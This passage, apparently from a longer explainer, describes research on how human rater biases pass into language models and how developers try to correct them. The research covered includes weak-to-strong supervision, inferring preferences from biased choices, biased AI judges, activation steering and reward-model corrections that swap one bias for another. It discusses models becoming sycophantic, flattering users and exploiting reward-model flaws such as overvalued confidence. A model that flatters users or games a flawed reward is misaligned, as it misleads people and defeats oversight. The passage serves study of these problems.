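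One explanation is that warmth and agreement often occur together in human writing. Someone comforting a friend may not correct a mistake, so a model that learns to sound comforting may also learn to leave mistakes uncorrected. Raters could then cause sycophancy by rewarding kindness, even if they never preferred a false answer to a true one. This would also help explain why a model can become much more sycophantic even though raters favour agreement only modestly in their preference labels.

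The experiment does not rule out a role for raters. GPT-4o, one of the five models, had already been trained on human feedback, and the new examples may have brought out a tendency it learned then. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a base model that has had no such feedback on the same warm examples. They could also train reward models on pairs of answers that are equally warm but differ in whether they correct the user, and check whether optimisation still increases agreement.

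## Can a model become less biased than the people it learned from?

Training can remove human errors as well as copy or strengthen them. If a model learns from many people, their mistakes may cancel out. Developers can also try to work out what a biased rater really wanted, replace the rater with a program or another model, or correct the bias directly. All of these have had some success in experiments.

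### Averaging over many people

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a certain level, then had it play against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data.

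They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. At temperature T, each probability is usually raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Near temperature 0, the model therefore almost always makes the most likely move, which works like a majority vote among the players.

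The table shows the effect of the vote in two invented chess positions. In both, 40% of players find the best move. In the first position, the other players divide equally among six blunders. In the second, 45% choose the same tempting blunder and the rest divide equally among three other blunders.

| How often the model finds the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
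| Scattered blunders | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One shared blunder | 40% | 43% | 0% |

The vote removes scattered mistakes, but it turns a mistake made by 45% of players into one the model always makes. The earlier nurse example shows the same sharpening.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are too similar for a vote to help much. In positions that occurred often, moves varied least in the 1500 data and most in the 1000 data. This fits their explanation, but three datasets are a small test of it. The researchers also stress that removing errors this way does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert would.

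In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the voting effect with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a random part of the facts and made up the rest, then trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts would give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 would give many different wrong ones.

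Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A majority vote may therefore give the wrong answer. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about contracts, their answers can outnumber a misconception that most of the public holds. This does not help with superstitions about broken mirrors, because people repeat them far more often than experts correct them.

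### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model may also know enough to disregard some of its supervisor's mistakes. To test this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a human rater. The small model labelled a set of examples, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is

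performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, as a reward model does, they usually recovered only about 10%.

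The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of the shared answers must have been wrong. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that reinforced the students' own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

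These models date from 2023, and a small model's errors may be a poor substitute for human ones. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a weak model's, because it has learned so much about human behaviour. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices suggests this concern is reasonable.

A student model can most easily become more accurate than its supervisor when the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. The student learns new things from the supervisor, and its own knowledge corrects some of the supervisor's errors.

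In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse which errors a student model inherits from its supervisor, using students simple enough to describe with linear equations. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A rater's careless slips follow no pattern that a student could learn, but a consistent preference for confident answers is a simple rule that a capable model could easily learn, so filtering is least likely to remove that kind of error.

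Misleading patterns in the data can also prevent the student from improving. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their mathematical model, a student given enough labels always outperforms the supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. Otherwise, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In their image experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can disrupt a student's learning when the new data differ from the old.

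Comparing supervisors cannot reveal an error they all make. If every rater scores confident answers 10 points too high, the scores look the same as if confident answers were 10 points better. Li and Cai prove a general version of this and show that developers can resolve the ambiguity with some labels known to be correct. Developers need enough of these labels to determine how much to trust each supervisor, but the number doesn't have to grow with the complexity of the student model.

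### Working backwards from biased choices

If developers know how people make mistakes, they can use that knowledge to infer what people want. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their program calculates how likely each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given a person's choices.

One bias they included is hyperbolic discounting, which makes rewards that are close in time disproportionately attractive. It gives a reward a present value of

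value / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a vegetarian meal at 10, and k is 1 when the delay is in minutes. She sets out from a place 3 minutes from a doughnut shop and 5 minutes from a vegetarian café, and her route to the café passes the shop. At the start, the doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still 2 minutes away, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3. She buys the doughnut.

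An observer who assumes that people choose rationally would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. The program can allow for the possibility that she gave in to temptation, which is more plausible if she bought them at this shop when another branch was closer to where she started. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed such choices to people, who also explained some of them by temptation or false beliefs. But the researchers had specified which biases the program should allow for.

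Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program could not work out both a person's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describes behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Suppose a rater always prefers a flattering answer to an accurate one. Each row of the table explains her choices perfectly.

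| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | She picks what she wants |
| Accuracy | She picks what she wants, except that flattery misleads her |
| Accuracy | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks flattering answers out of habit |

More labels of the same kind would not help us choose between the explanations, because the explanation in each row predicts them equally well. The choice matters because a model that serves her wishes should flatter her if the first explanation is correct and tell her the truth if the second is.

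When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not solve the problem either. A short extra instruction can turn any explanation of someone's behaviour into the claim that the person wants to do exactly what they do and does it perfectly. This absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. A realistic account of human psychology, with all its biases, is probably much more complex, so a preference for simplicity may even count against it.

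One reply to the theorem is that people understand one another's preferences quite well by assuming, for example, that others are roughly sensible and that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions could solve the problem, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions, because a program still has to assume something about when their statements are honest and well informed.

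A more practical reply is to measure the bias on questions with known answers. If raters choose confident wrong answers 15 percentage points too often on factual questions, developers could correct for the same amount elsewhere. This assumes that the bias is equally strong when nobody knows the right answer. The evidence from preference labels gives some reason to doubt that, since the preference for agreement varied with the subject and the user's attitude.

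Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021) that an irrational person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the irrationality is modelled correctly. If the woman at the doughnut shop had been perfectly patient and had walked to the café and eaten there, an observer who knew she was patient would learn only that she values the meal more than the doughnut. An observer who knows how impatient she is can learn more from her change of mind. Her first choice shows that the meal is worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the doughnut, and her second shows that it is worth less than 3 times as much.

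The same paper found that when a system treated a person's systematic irrationality as random noise, its inferences could be less accurate than its initial guess. This matters for RLHF because the Bradley–Terry formula makes a similar assumption. It assumes that a rater usually picks the better answer and otherwise errs at random, with more errors when the answers are close in quality.

### Proofs, tests and AI judges

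For some tasks, developers can replace human judgement with an automatic check. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how convincing the proof sounds. It does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, and the theorem prover in the syllogism competition had the same weakness.

Tests of computer code show only that a program gives the right output for particular inputs, which a person usually chooses. Wen and colleagues based their reward on two tests, which built in people's habit of checking only simple cases, even though no person judged the programs during training.

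Training on tasks with checkable answers may reduce biases on other tasks, as Ge and colleagues suggest for choices between gambles, but anchors continued to influence reasoning models in Kraishan's study of business decisions. Developers still depend on people or other models to judge what a program cannot check, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether advice about a divorce is wise.

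Using a language model as the judge saves money and avoids fatigue, but it introduces the model's own biases. In a 2024 study, Ryan Koo and colleagues had 15 language models compare one another's answers and tested them for six biases, including preferring their own answers, favouring an answer because of its position, and following a claim in the prompt that most people preferred one answer. On average, the models showed signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

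*CogBias* used the same benchmark in 2026 to test whether reversing the order of two answers changed a model's verdict. The verdict changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time, so some of these changes may come from indecision between similar answers. Even so, the verdicts are unreliable as a training signal. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the best current judges.

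Developers can reduce the effect of order by showing an AI judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. This does not correct a judge's preferences about content or style. In a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, Claude and GPT-3.5 more than 90% of the time preferred an answer that had been padded without adding information. The newer AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested similarly favoured flattery.

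A panel of judges from different developers can cancel out some of these biases only if the judges make different mistakes. But language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's answers. Developers also train reward models on labels from earlier reward models, as with the Skywork collection, so an error that began with human raters could persist through several generations of models.

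### Steering a model away from a bias

If a bias corresponds to a pattern inside the model, developers may be able to weaken it without any retraining. *CogBias* tested this with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same task but opposite advice. For example, one prompt said that options listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other said that order is no guide to quality. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each kind of prompt and took the difference, v. They then replaced the numbers h at one layer of the model with

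h − α × v,

where α controls the strength of the change.

In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the best steering settings reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. This score is the share of answers that count as biased, and the researchers treat 0.5 as the level without steering, so a 28% reduction would lower it to 0.36. Steering hardly affected Llama's performance on 25 other tests. Qwen lost an average of 19 percentage points when the researchers steered it away from judgement biases such as anchoring, and 11 points for biases in processing information. It lost about a point or less for social biases and for the habit of choosing the first option.

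It is doubtful that the method found the biases themselves. Changing the model's numbers in random directions also reduced the bias score, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. A direction learned for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the directions capture something common to many biases. But almost any disturbance of the right size might make a model less likely to give its usual biased answer, which would also fit Qwen's loss of ability. The researchers tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model, with 100 examples per family, so the best results may also be partly due to luck.

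An earlier version of the experiment compared prompts with and without an instruction to avoid bias. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, but the researchers concluded that it was detecting the instruction. The revised prompts both contain advice, which removes that problem. However, the direction could still represent the difference between advice that encourages bias and advice that discourages it, which may not be what causes the bias when a prompt contains no advice.

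### When one correction causes another bias

Correcting a reward model can have side effects too, because its errors may partly offset one another. Suppose a long, correct answer gets 2 points for its content and 1 for its length, and a short, wrong answer gets 1 point for its content and 1.5 for its confident tone. The correct answer wins by 3 points to 2.5. If developers remove the reward for length, the correct answer loses by 2 points to 2.5, and optimisation then favours the wrong answer because of its confident tone.

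In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with and without a penalty on long answers. The table compares training with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
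| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's confidence also became less informative. The penalty reduced the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the correction had succeeded.

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes. One likely reason confidence rose is that hedges make answers longer and the reward model already gave them lower scores, as other studies of reward models have found. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left the model less room to work through the question, so the experiment does not show that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy.

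Length could also be connected to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A penalty on length might therefore favour false reassurance, although the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. Conversely, a penalty on agreement, such as the one *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes, could push a model towards some other feature that the reward model overvalues.

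The usual way of testing a corrected reward model can miss these effects. Developers normally have it score a fixed set of answers, but training then leads the language model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that identical scores on the fixed set can be followed by very different results after training. In their mathematical example, the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects and does harm, depending on the starting language model. Developers cannot distinguish these cases by taking more measurements of the same answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer.

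They found the same problem in a published method for removing length bias. The method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers in one test. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the original. This comparison matters more for training, because optimisation selects between answers to the same question. The correction by Fein and colleagues, which subtracts a feature from a reward model's internal representation, did better, improving the selected answers for four of five reward models.

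Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases. Five led to worse answers in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers after optimisation but did not check whether other biases had grown, and the rest did not measure answer quality after optimisation. For most of these corrections, the published results cannot rule out that one bias replaced another, though the review does not show that the corrections failed.

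The paper recommends using the corrected reward to train or select answers from at least two different language models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These checks would have revealed the overconfidence in the Llama experiment, but they can't detect a shift towards a feature that nobody thought to measure, so developers still need some idea of which mistakes to look for.
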